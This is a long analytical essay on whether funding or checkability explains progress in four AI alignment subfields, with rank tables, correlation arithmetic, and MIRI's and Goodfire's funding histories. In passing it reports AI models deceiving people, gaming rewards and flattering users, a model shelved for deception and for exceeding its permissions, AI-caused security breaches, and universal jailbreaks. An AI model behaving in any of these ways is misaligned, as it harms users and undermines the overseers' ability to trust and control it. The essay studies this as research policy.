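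Tiling agents, which Demski still works on, is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor or a modified version of itself. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from simply accepting whatever a successor with the same logic can prove. The theorem shows that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that endorsed all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. "Logical Induction" partly avoids the problem by using probabilities, and proves a limited form of self-trust. Andrew Critch responded to the problem by extending the theorem to reasoners with limited resources, a result MIRI announced in the same 2020 newsletter. He used it to study when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate.

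The Alignment Research Center works on related theory that is easier to test. Its researchers look for ways to estimate what a neural network will do from its internal structure, without running it many times. They can check these estimates against the network's actual outputs, except for behaviour too rare to show up in a practical number of runs. Safety researchers most want to rule out this rare behaviour.

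*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) questions a premise of much of this work, that agency is a definite property which some systems have. Hallgren surveys mathematical theories of agency from AI, biology, economics and other fields. He argues that calling something an agent compresses a description of it, and that people do this because it helps them predict what the thing will do. On this view, several definitions could be right for different purposes. This makes the search for a single theory look less promising, but it also suggests testing definitions by how well they predict behavior.

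### Too few people or too little feedback

*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) defends working without experiments. Altair is studying something in the real world, so his work isn't pure mathematics, where a theorem needs no application. But he can't see how experiments would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be extremely dangerous, and he thinks present AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already have enough information about agents from ordinary life and only need to understand it.

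Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what computers could and couldn't do, before anyone had built a modern one, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed. Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't rerun the origin of the universe, and nuclear physicists, who got their first detonations mostly right. He suggests that agent foundations might succeed too if it had as many researchers as those fields.

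The strongest version of the underfunding explanation is that the subfield has never had more than a few dozen people, too few to reasonably be expected to complete a science in a decade. Its proven results are also more secure than most results in alignment. Researchers will still be able to rely on the theorems about logical inductors when today's benchmarks are obsolete.

An anonymous reader replied to the post, arguing that people remember elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did, so elegance is a poor guide to relevance. Researchers can also study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and a theory that explains neither may not explain the first dangerous system either. The reader suspected that computation was a lucky exception, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat definition.

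Another commenter answered that Galileo, Einstein and Turing reached basic concepts through thought, and that a few such successes could justify many failures. The critic replied that scientists kept those ideas because they survived comparison with observations. This seems right about physics, and it weakens two of Altair's examples. Nuclear physicists had years of laboratory measurements before the first detonation, and cosmologists have telescopes. Neither group could run the final experiment in advance, but both had plenty of data that could prove them wrong. More staff helped them partly because the data let them discard bad ideas.

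Computation is the better precedent for Altair, because the concept was tested by comparing definitions rather than by experiment. In the 1930s, Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Logicians took this as strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Agent foundations could aim for the same kind of agreement. Logical induction shows a little of it, since one simple criterion implies ten properties that people had wanted for other reasons. But the range of theories in Hallgren's survey suggests that definitions of agency have not converged.

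Altair is right that nobody has tried the subfield at scale, so its slow progress doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. But the case for expansion depends on whether new researchers would eliminate bad definitions or just add more. MIRI's experience between 2017 and 2020 is only a modest reason to worry that they would add more, because that research was private and had different aims. Funding a few dozen more people and asking independent teams to define the same concept would test both explanations for the slow progress, and would cost a fraction of what companies spend on post-training.

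Agent foundations gets a grade of 1–2 on the scale used for the other subfields. Logical induction supports a 2 because it completely solves part of the question of what an agent is, under idealised conditions, though much of the work that builds on it came from its authors' colleagues. The case for a 1 is that nobody has used any of these theories to design a safe system. The results also seem to have had little use outside the subfield, as no major developer is known to rely on them when training a model or deciding whether to release one.

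### What automated proofs would change

AI systems can now prove theorems at the level of published research, which could ease the subfield's shortage of labour. The appendices of *Logical Induction* contain about 50 pages of proofs, and AI might now do much of that work in days. Researchers can also have AI write proofs in a formal language that a simple program checks line by line, so they don't have to trust the AI. For a subfield this small, this help might be worth more than a large grant.

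But correct proofs would not show whether researchers had defined the right thing. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty. They responded by collecting the properties that people wanted and looking for a definition that had them all.

AI could speed up that process. It could check within hours whether a proposed definition has the properties on a list, whether it is equivalent to a rival one, or whether it has an absurd consequence that would have taken a person months to find. This would give researchers feedback the subfield has mostly lacked, and they would discard poor definitions sooner. People would still have to decide what goes on the list, and two researchers with different lists could each find a definition that satisfies their own and still disagree.

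This gives the underfunding explanation a fairly clear test over the next few years. If a shortage of labour has held the subfield back, making proofs easier to produce should bring its researchers closer to agreement on definitions. If they prove many more theorems but still have just as many rival definitions, the labour shortage was probably not the main problem.

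## Comparing the four subfields and what else differs between them

Post-training has a grade of 2 for progress on its own goals, and interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations each have 1–2. The table lists these grades beside each subfield's rank for funding and checkability, from 4 (most) to 1 (least).

| Subfield | Funding | Checkability | Progress | Main reason for the progress grade | Strongest case for a different one |
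|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | 4 | 4 | 2 | Gains carry over to unseen tests and larger models, but leading models still misreport their work | 3: some researchers think current methods will be enough |
| Interpretability | 3 | 2 | 1–2 | Auditors found a planted goal, but sparse autoencoders did badly on tasks with known answers | 1: no tool reliably uncovers hidden goals |
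| Scalable oversight | 2 | 3 | 1–2 | Debate helps judges who lack a text, but much less when the AI's advantage is skill | 2: basic methods have worked better than one expert expected |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | Logical induction solves one idealised problem, but nobody has built a safe system on it | 1: few people outside the subfield use its results |

Post-training averaged 3.5 for checkability and the other three subfields each averaged 2.75, so the order of those three is a judgement call. Agent foundations ranks last because a correct proof is such weak evidence of progress toward the subfield's goal. Scalable oversight ranks above interpretability because, until 2025, researchers agreed more readily about the result of a debate experiment than about what a feature meant. Someone who cares more about how close a test comes to the target would reverse those two.

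Some researchers would give post-training a 3. Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

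Other researchers are less reassured. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) describes models that deceived people, exploited flaws in their rewards, and flattered users so much that developers had to withdraw them. Jan Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Dalrymple also revised his estimate before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and overstepping its permissions. OpenAI's decision is the best reason to leave the grade at 2.

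For scalable oversight, the best support for a firm 2 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. He told Transformer that basic methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But he expects many things to break once models are far more capable than people, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

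### One swap decides the winner

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. The funding ranks (4, 3, 2, 1) and the checkability ranks (4, 2, 3, 1) differ by one place each for interpretability and scalable oversight, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

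The next table compares both causes with four possible rankings of progress, with ranks listed in the order post-training, interpretability, scalable oversight, agent foundations. Tied subfields each get the average of the ranks they would have taken.

| Progress ranking | Correlation with funding | Correlation with checkability |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (hypothetical) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 (hypothetical) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
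| 4, 2, 2, 2 (the grades, with 1–2 as 1.5) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5 (use outside the subfield) | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Funding would fit perfectly if interpretability had made more progress than scalable oversight, and checkability would if the reverse were true. The grades tie the two subfields, so both explanations score 0.77. Any ranking with post-training first would get the same score here, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

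Each grade of 1–2 could be a 1 or a 2, which gives eight possible sets of grades. Funding fits better in the two sets where interpretability gets a 2 and scalable oversight a 1, and checkability fits better in the two where those grades are reversed. They fit equally well in the other four.

The last row, use outside the subfield, favours funding, but commercial demand could explain this, because a company that needs a tool will both fund it and use it. That would make funding look more effective than it is.

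The checkability figures also depend on how the four criteria are combined. The unranked averages correlate perfectly with the grades because both put post-training first and the other three subfields in a tie. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a subfield's results help sell chatbots, would match the grades just as well. The correlation is 0.54 using only cost and agreement, and 0.26 using only target and safety. One more point for post-training on either target or safety would raise the second figure to 0.54.

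The effects of funding and checkability have also become harder to separate. After the sparse autoencoder tests of 2025, the score for agreement about at least some interpretability claims rose from about 2 to about 4 out of 5. If that holds for the subfield generally, interpretability's average checkability score rises to 3.25, above scalable oversight's. The checkability ranking then becomes 4, 3, 2, 1, the same as the funding ranking, so no ranking of progress could favour one cause over the other.

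A regression, which estimates the separate effect of each cause, would not solve this. The equation would be

progress = a + b × funding + c × checkability + error

Estimating three unknowns (a, b and c) from four subfields leaves only one degree of freedom for judging how wrong the estimates might be. At the usual 5% threshold, an estimated effect would have to be about 12.7 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with about 2.4 times if there were ten subfields. The correlation of 0.8 between the two causes also multiplies the standard errors by 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or about 1.67.

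Researchers could get more cases by comparing agendas instead of subfields. Shallow Review covers about 70 agendas but does not include public funding figures, so they would have to use headcounts as a proxy for funding. Many agendas also share people, and researchers would have to grade each one's progress.

### Cases that would separate money from checkability

We could separate the effects of funding and checkability by comparing a well-funded subfield whose results are hard to check with a poorly funded one whose results are easy to check. The first should progress faster if funding matters more, and the second should if checkability does. None of the four subfields clearly fits either description as a whole, but parts of them do.

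The best example of well-funded, hard-to-check work is in post-training, where the same budget has improved ratings far more than honesty. MIRI's private research between 2017 and 2020 and work on sparse autoencoders before 2025 were also well funded and had little outside checking, and both proved disappointing.

All three examples suggest that checkability matters more than money, but they are not a fair sample. People can easily miss a success that is hard to check, so the known cases of well-funded, hard-to-check work will include too many failures. People know about MIRI's failure only because its leaders admitted it.

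Examples of easily checked work on small budgets are more common. Cheap linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and Claude agents recovered most of the performance gap in weak-to-strong generalisation for about $18,000. Just outside post-training, researchers found that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave much more widely, which they call emergent misalignment. Arb Research describes this as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and at most about 50 people work on it.

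In these cases, small budgets led to quick progress, but not on the target problem. Probes find only what people have already labelled. The weak-to-strong gain reportedly disappeared in a production model. Research on emergent misalignment is valuable, but so far it has mostly identified a problem rather than solved it.

Agent foundations does not fit the checkability explanation well. Its results can be checked as quickly and with as much agreement as those of post-training, but it has moved little towards its goal. The explanation therefore works only if the checks also measure something close to the goal.

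The Alignment Research Center's work on estimating what a neural network will do may provide a better test. Only a few people do it, but according to Arb Research it has a numerical target, which is to match or beat the accuracy of sampling the network's outputs. Agent foundations has a similarly small budget, so if the researchers reach this target while agent foundations remains divided over definitions, that would be good evidence that checkability matters.

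Adversarial robustness, the attempt to make models withstand deliberate attacks, is a possible example from outside the four subfields of work that was checkable and comparatively well funded but still progressed slowly. Gleave reports that universal jailbreaks reached a 100% success rate on frontier models within a week of testing.

### Harder goals

Some goals may be harder than others regardless of how much people spend or measure. Arb Research gives most agendas a target case (average, pessimistic or worst-case), which reflects how optimistic the approach's assumptions are about the problem it will have to solve. Post-training and weak-to-strong generalisation have average-case targets. Agent foundations, tiling agents and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda have worst-case targets, as do debate and reverse engineering.

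Post-training's easier target depends on many assumptions, including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that training for desired behaviour will also prevent undesired behaviour. If these are true, the problem is much smaller from the start. Agent foundations researchers try not to rely on such assumptions.

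The subfield with the most money and the easiest checks therefore has the easiest goal, and the one with the least money has one of the hardest. This makes the effects of both funding and checkability look larger than they are. It probably exaggerates the effect of checkability more, because a worst case is hard to plan for partly because nobody can observe it in advance.

A subfield's difficulty also depends on whose statement of the goal the grader uses. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Altair wrote that his project aimed to understand the classic alignment problems through formal definitions, so that people could avoid, postpone or solve them more effectively. It was not meant to solve most of them itself. By this standard, logical induction is a clear success and agent foundations might deserve a firm 2. The grade of 1–2 is based on the more ambitious goal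 of designing safe systems, which widens the gap between agent foundations and post-training.

### Different ages

Agent foundations has had more time than the other subfields. MIRI turned to it in 2013, four years before the modern version of RLHF and about five before the proposal for AI debate. If progress depended mainly on time, it would be ahead. Its progress per year is worse than its grade suggests, so correcting for age would strengthen both the funding and the checkability explanations. But the correction should be small, because an older subfield may have already solved its easier problems.

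Interpretability has the opposite problem. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the source of the earlier headcounts, six of the ten interpretability groups were founded in 2024, and they have 57 of the 122 staff. Many of those people have probably worked on interpretability elsewhere, but groups that are about a year old have had little time to turn their money into results. This makes funding look less effective than it is. The comparison between interpretability and scalable oversight is also close enough that a little more time could change which explanation fits better.

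### Who chooses each subfield

The subfields also attract different people. Arb Research classifies post-training and weak-to-strong generalisation as engineering, sparse coding as a mix of engineering and "cognitive" work, and agent foundations as cognitive. Agent foundations offers little money, so the people who stay tend to care enough about its questions to accept that. It may also keep people who, like Altair, don't expect experiments to help.

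If researchers who want quick feedback go elsewhere, agent foundations will have fewer tests partly because the people who would have built them are missing. Some of the apparent effect of weak checkability would then come from who stayed, so the comparison would overstate the effect of checkability, although it is hard to say by how much.

Differences in talent are less likely to explain the gaps between the other three subfields, because some of the same people work in more than one. Paul Christiano helped develop modern RLHF and debate. Joshua Engels worked on the 113-task test of sparse autoencoders and on the scaling of oversight, both published in 2025.

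If good engineers choose post-training because companies pay well, their skill is part of what the money buys, so controlling for it would make funding look less effective than it is. Preferences for a subfield distort the comparison only if they would remain at equal pay. Such preferences may be strong. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

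### Borrowed models and shared tools

Post-training owes part of its success to work that developers did mainly to make models more capable. As late as 2019, prominent researchers were debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. They had in mind systems that learned by trial and error in simulated environments, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Developers then began training models on huge amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately" as a result. Post-training therefore doesn't have to teach a model from scratch what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

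Alignment researchers have also been able to make mistakes and correct them because companies have released many models, each somewhat better than the last. Garriga-Alonso gives this as a reason alignment has been easier than he expected. Steady releases help most in post-training, where developers quickly learn how each version behaves with users.

Scalable oversight also needed better models, since the first AI debaters were too weak to argue well. Interpretability needed open models to study. Agent foundations has used almost nothing from capabilities research, though AI systems that write proofs may change that. The subfields that gained most from that research are therefore the ones with more money and outside tests, which makes the effects of funding and checkability look stronger than they are. Counting these gains as funding would make the resource explanation look better, but they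 come from spending that no alignment funder controls.

The subfields also borrow from one another. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes building an aligned model with robust training and amplified oversight, its term for scalable oversight, and using interpretability to make both more effective. If this works, money spent on interpretability will produce progress that graders credit to oversight or post-training. Snow would have had a similar problem if clean water from the Lambeth Company had leaked into its rival's pipes. Spillovers like this make the subfields' records more alike, which hides some of the effect of funding and checkability.

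### When a success stops counting as alignment

RLHF began as alignment research and is now a normal part of making a chatbot. A keyword count gives 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but much of that growth came from ordinary machine learning papers with no stated safety purpose.

Headcounts have the same problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* acknowledges that its list leaves out, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmark testing and new alignment methods. As a method becomes standard, more of its users will fall into this group.

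Failures also drop out. Shallow Review moves agendas without public output during the year to the end of its list and puts those known to be inactive in a "Graveyard". A sample drawn only from the main list will therefore miss some of the clearest successes and failures. Because companies can adopt checkable work more easily, losing successes lowers its apparent progress. Losing failures probably raises the apparent progress of hard-to-check work. Both make the subfields look more alike, which biases the comparison against finding an effect of funding or checkability.

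The ranking of the middle two subfields also depends on where their boundaries are drawn. If training on feedback from AI systems counts as scalable oversight, that subfield has a method used in commercial chatbots and a stronger case for a score of 2. If linear probes count as ordinary machine learning, interpretability loses much of its best evidence. Together, these choices would put scalable oversight ahead and favour checkability. Counting AI feedback as post-training and probes as interpretability removes that advantage.

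The most important boundary is whether post-training counts as alignment research or product work. If it counts as product work, only three subfields remain, all graded 1–2, which leaves no difference in progress for funding or checkability to explain.

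## Testing whether results attract funding or funding produces results

Post-training may have advanced because companies spent heavily on it, or companies may have spent heavily because it was already advancing. The rankings would look the same either way because they don't show which came first, so grading the subfields more carefully wouldn't help.

### How progress brings in money

Charitable funders have to choose among projects they only partly understand, so the easiest grants to defend are those for legible results, whose value an outsider can see without sharing the researcher's assumptions. A chatbot that follows instructions better is legible, but a new definition of agency usually isn't, even if it is correct. Evaluations and benchmarks reportedly received 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, which fits this account, although governments also wanted such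 tests at the time.

Companies fund what they expect to sell, and a small experiment can show them what might. In 2017, a simulated robot learned to backflip from less than an hour of human judgement. InstructGPT came five years later, and ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022 showed how many people wanted the product. By keyword count, preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023 and 1,010 in 2024. Most of the effort therefore came after the method had worked on a small scale.

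Researchers also choose their subfields. Doctoral students need publications within a few years, so quick experiments attract them, and their stipends often come from universities rather than alignment funders. Preprints on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 while itemised grants stayed very small. Some funding estimates multiply headcount by a cost per person, and this is the only kind available for company research. These estimates include some reverse causation, because a student who joins interpretability for its recent results raises the subfield's estimated budget.

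### A funder whose money does nothing

Suppose a funder splits $10 million a year between two subfields, A and B, in proportion to the previous year's visible results. A produces eight results a year and B produces two, regardless of funding. A therefore gets $8 million and B gets $2 million, or $1 million per result in each subfield. Giving B another $2 million would not increase its output, though someone who saw only these figures might expect it to double.

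Now suppose that every million dollars buys one result in either subfield, and that A's early lead was luck. A happened to get eight results in the first year and B two, so the funder gives them $8 million and $2 million. They again produce eight results and two, and the split repeats indefinitely. The figures are the same as before, but now funding determines the number of results. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to give B $8 million for a reason other than its results. B would still produce two results in the first case but eight in the second.

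Without such a change, ordinary year-to-year variation can help a little. In the table below, money again has no effect and results vary by chance. The funder starts with an even split, then allocates money according to the previous year's results.

| Year | A's funding | A's results | B's funding | B's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 8 | $5 million | 2 |
| 2 | $8 million | 6 | $2 million | 4 |
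| 3 | $6 million | 9 | $4 million | 1 |
| 4 | $9 million | 7 | $1 million | 3 |

The timing suggests that results attract funding, rather than funding producing results. From year 2 on, A's funding in millions of dollars equals its number of results from the year before, and A tended to produce fewer results in the years when it had more money (the correlation is −0.71). Comparing the subfields' four-year averages makes funding look effective, because A averages $7 million and 7.5 results a year, while B averages $3 million and 2.5 results.

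### MIRI's grants and one expert's opinion

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding MIRI, so these grants are an unusually well-documented case of a result changing a budget. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August.

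The decision followed a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics did most of the reviewing, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. With one exception, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

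MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviewers could not have distinguished a good agenda from a bad one.

The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of the technical advisers, heard a presentation and wrote reviews.

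In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributed the increase largely to a "very positive review" of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. The funder had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) also linked the funder's improved opinion to the logical induction paper.

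MIRI already had the result when it received the smaller grant. Before the larger grant, MIRI wrote the result up and a trusted outsider vouched for it. The increase therefore depended at least as much on whether others could judge the work as on MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy also gave a reason unrelated to MIRI's work. By then it had made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its published reasoning doesn't show how much of the increase each reason explains.

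Later grants did not depend on new results that outsiders could see. In 2019 a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before, but gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million, more than its three earlier general-support grants combined. MIRI was keeping its newer research private at the time, and in 2020 its leaders concluded that this research had largely failed.

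Private donors then gave even more. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists 2021 gifts to MIRI of $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. One good review had helped raise MIRI's funding in 2017, but these much larger gifts came after MIRI had admitted failure.

### Investors and Goodfire

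Investors have also put more money into interpretability after disappointing results. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders after simple probes outperformed them. On 17 April the start-up Goodfire, which had released open-source sparse autoencoders in January, announced that it had raised $50 million. The investors included Anthropic, and the company was less than a year old, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

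Funding rounds usually take weeks or months to negotiate, so the investors had probably decided before DeepMind's report. The next round is more informative because the negative results had been public for more than ten months and other groups had found similar problems. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion on 5 February 2026.

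Investors may not have thought those results mattered much. Goodfire sells a platform for understanding and altering models, and customers could find it useful even if sparse autoencoders are a poor guide to a model's concepts. Investors also had other reasons to fund the company. The investment firm Work-Bench wrote in *Goodfire raises 150m series b to advance the frontier of ai interpretability* that it had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company.

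Later in 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were urgently trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* adds that the price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. In November, the two companies instead agreed that Goodfire would place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs.

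The breaches gave OpenAI a reason to pay for interpretability that didn't depend on any new paper. But research also had some influence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. Cammarata has argued in a blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought, and other researchers have responded with both praise and scepticism. If his work helped attract the offer, it did so before researchers had agreed on whether he was right.

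Funders with different information may therefore respond differently to the same evidence. DeepMind's team ran the tests itself and cut its spending on the method within the same month. Outside investors had less reason to treat those tests as decisive and more reason to care about customers and people they trusted. As a result, funding is a poor measure of scientific progress even where good tests exist.

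### Whether funders search where the light is good

Critics of alignment funding worry that funders favor problems where progress is easy to check, even if the most important problems are elsewhere. In a 2023 online exchange, John Wentworth argued that a field which concentrates on problems with good feedback will neglect the most dangerous ones. He reasoned that people probably don't need much research to stop a failure they can see coming, and that the failures that might kill everyone are the ones nobody can see in advance.

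Wentworth argued mainly against large-scale government funding. Politicians can't judge the research, so they would defer to the field's accepted experts, and as weak projects filled the field, those experts would increasingly be people who produced them. He compared the result to a folk tale in which a leprechaun shows a farmer the tree where gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, leaves to get a shovel, and returns to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. Good work might still get funded, but newcomers and outside decision-makers wouldn't be able to find it.

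Cancer research has the same problem, according to Wentworth, but it still makes steady progress because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no comparable signal. He thought existing charitable funders did better than governments would, because they understood alignment well enough to take it seriously before it was popular.

Other participants thought this gave charitable funders too much credit. One had talked to grantmakers and concluded that they mostly relied on superficial markers and rarely studied the technical details, so spreading money more evenly might not do much worse. The same person pointed out that France, where the state pays for many secure academic posts, had won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States. Another commenter said that machine learning is huge and, as far as they knew, largely publicly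 funded, and still makes good progress.

Both examples are weaker than they look, because outsiders can check proofs and benchmark scores more easily than they can judge whether alignment research is relevant. They do support public funding for empirical subfields such as interpretability, where one participant thought the problem would be less severe. Wentworth accepted that such work often gets excellent feedback and may provide a foundation for harder problems, but he objected to a field that did nothing else.

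Open Philanthropy's record only partly supports the streetlight criticism. Its 2016 reviewers rated agent foundations poorly, but it still gave MIRI money, partly because other funders were unlikely to. In 2017 Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that this kind of research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He still wanted to fund enough of it to find out whether he was wrong, and thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for that. Open Philanthropy was deliberately funding work whose results are harder to check, though on a limited budget.

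Funders also have a good reason to follow results, because if they all ignored them, weak projects would last as long as good ones. A funder who stops paying for a drug that fails its trials is doing the job properly, and so is one who moves money from a disappointing method to a promising one. The DeepMind team made sensible use of its own evidence when it cut back on sparse autoencoders.

This defence is strongest where visible results are a fair sample of real ones. In the earlier example, two subfields make equal progress but observers recognise nine advances from one and three from the other. A funder who divides $10 million in proportion to visible results would give them $7.5 million and $2.5 million. Average past results may also be a poor guide to what the next million dollars would achieve. An established subfield might have all the people it can use while a neglected one turns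 good researchers away.

If funders are good at spotting which subfields are about to succeed, funding will be highly correlated with success whether or not the money contributed to it. This makes it hard to tell from a comparison of subfields whether funding produces results.

### What the dates show

There are three ways to separate the two directions of cause: compare the dates of results and funding, look for money that arrived before there were results to reward, and look for changes in funding that had nothing to do with results. For the first, economists often use a method that Clive Granger proposed in 1969, which in its simplest form here would be

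progressₜ = a + b × progressₜ₋₁ + c × fundingₜ₋₁ + error

where t is the year. If c is clearly above zero, last year's funding helps to predict this year's progress even after allowing for last year's progress. Swapping the two variables tests the opposite direction. The method needs many years of consistent data, which none of the four subfields has, and one year may be far too short a delay for theoretical research. It can also be misleading when people anticipate events. Umbrella sales may rise before a storm, but they don't cause it, and an investor who correctly expects a breakthrough will also pay before it happens.

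The table therefore compares only the order of the main events.

| Subfield | Results before money | Money before results |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based post-training | A cheap experiment in 2017 and InstructGPT in 2022 came before the rush of the following years | Company budgets paid for later refinements, but few public figures exist |
| Interpretability | Years of papers came before the large investments of 2025 and 2026 | DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope before anyone knew how useful sparse autoencoders would be |
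| Scalable oversight | OpenAI offered $10 million in outside grants in December 2023, the month it published its weak-to-strong results | OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power in July 2023, five months before those results |
| Agent foundations | Logical induction came before MIRI's larger grant in 2017 | The grants of 2019 and 2020 came without any new public result |

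The first column has an entry for every subfield, so reverse causation is a real concern. It is probably strongest in post-training, where the method had to work before companies could sell it. Post-training's lead in funding is therefore partly a result of its early success, and the correlation between its funding and its progress overstates the money's effect. The money still helped, since larger reward models and more comparisons let real improvement continue for longer.

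The second column is more useful for judging what money can do, because these funders paid for something that didn't exist yet. Gemma Scope led to better tests, but the method did poorly on them. OpenAI's team produced its weak-to-strong experiments within months, with mixed results. MIRI's leaders gave up on the research its grants paid for. Redwood Research, in the neighbouring subfield of AI control, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, before it had a formal control agenda, and later became the best-known group in that area.

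These cases suggest that early money can produce research, and sometimes a new agenda, but they don't show a difference between checkable and uncheckable subfields. There are too few cases, and MIRI's secrecy makes it hard to compare with the others. Funders also chose these groups because they expected them to do well. Studying a change in funding that happened for an unrelated reason, such as a donor's sudden bankruptcy, would avoid this selection problem.

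## Using sudden changes in funding as a sharper test

When a donor goes bankrupt or a cryptocurrency investor gives away a fortune, a subfield's budget can change whatever its recent results were. Its output may then change too, but output also moves for other reasons, such as the arrival of a better AI model to study. Difference-in-differences uses a second subfield, whose budget did not change, to estimate how much of the movement would have happened anyway:

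effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is the subfield whose funding changed, B is the comparison, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after. Suppose A receives a large gift and its yearly results rise from 40 to 50, while B's rise from 20 to 26. The estimated effect of the gift is 10 − 6, or 4 results a year.

The calculation assumes that the two subfields would have followed the same trend without the gift. Nobody can observe what A would have done without it, so researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier years. The result also depends on how researchers measure growth. In the example, A gained four more results than B but grew by 25% against B's 30%, so the gift looks helpful in absolute numbers and harmful in percentages. Percentages are safer for alignment subfields because some have more than ten times as many people as others.

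Sparse coding shows why a subfield's growth should be compared with that of the rest of the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed 17 outputs for this branch of interpretability, and the 2025 edition listed 44. Over the same period, the estimated headcount rose from 10–50 to 50–100. But the reviewers also searched more thoroughly in 2025, and the rest of their links rose from about 283 to about 756. That is a 2.7-fold increase, compared with 2.6-fold for sparse coding, so the extra people brought no measurable gain relative to the rest of the field, though other agendas probably added people too.

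A single estimate of this kind shows only whether funding affects progress in one subfield. Testing whether funding produces progress only where others can check results requires estimates for two subfields, one where results are easy to check and one where they are hard to check.

### What makes a shock useful

A funding shock is a sudden change in a subfield's money for reasons unrelated to its recent results. Four things determine how much researchers can learn from one:

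- **Cause.** If funders cut a subfield because it was disappointing, reverse causation returns.
- **Size.** The change has to be large compared with the subfield's whole budget, after counting what other funders do in response.
- **Unevenness.** Some subfields must gain or lose much more than others, or there is nothing to compare them with.
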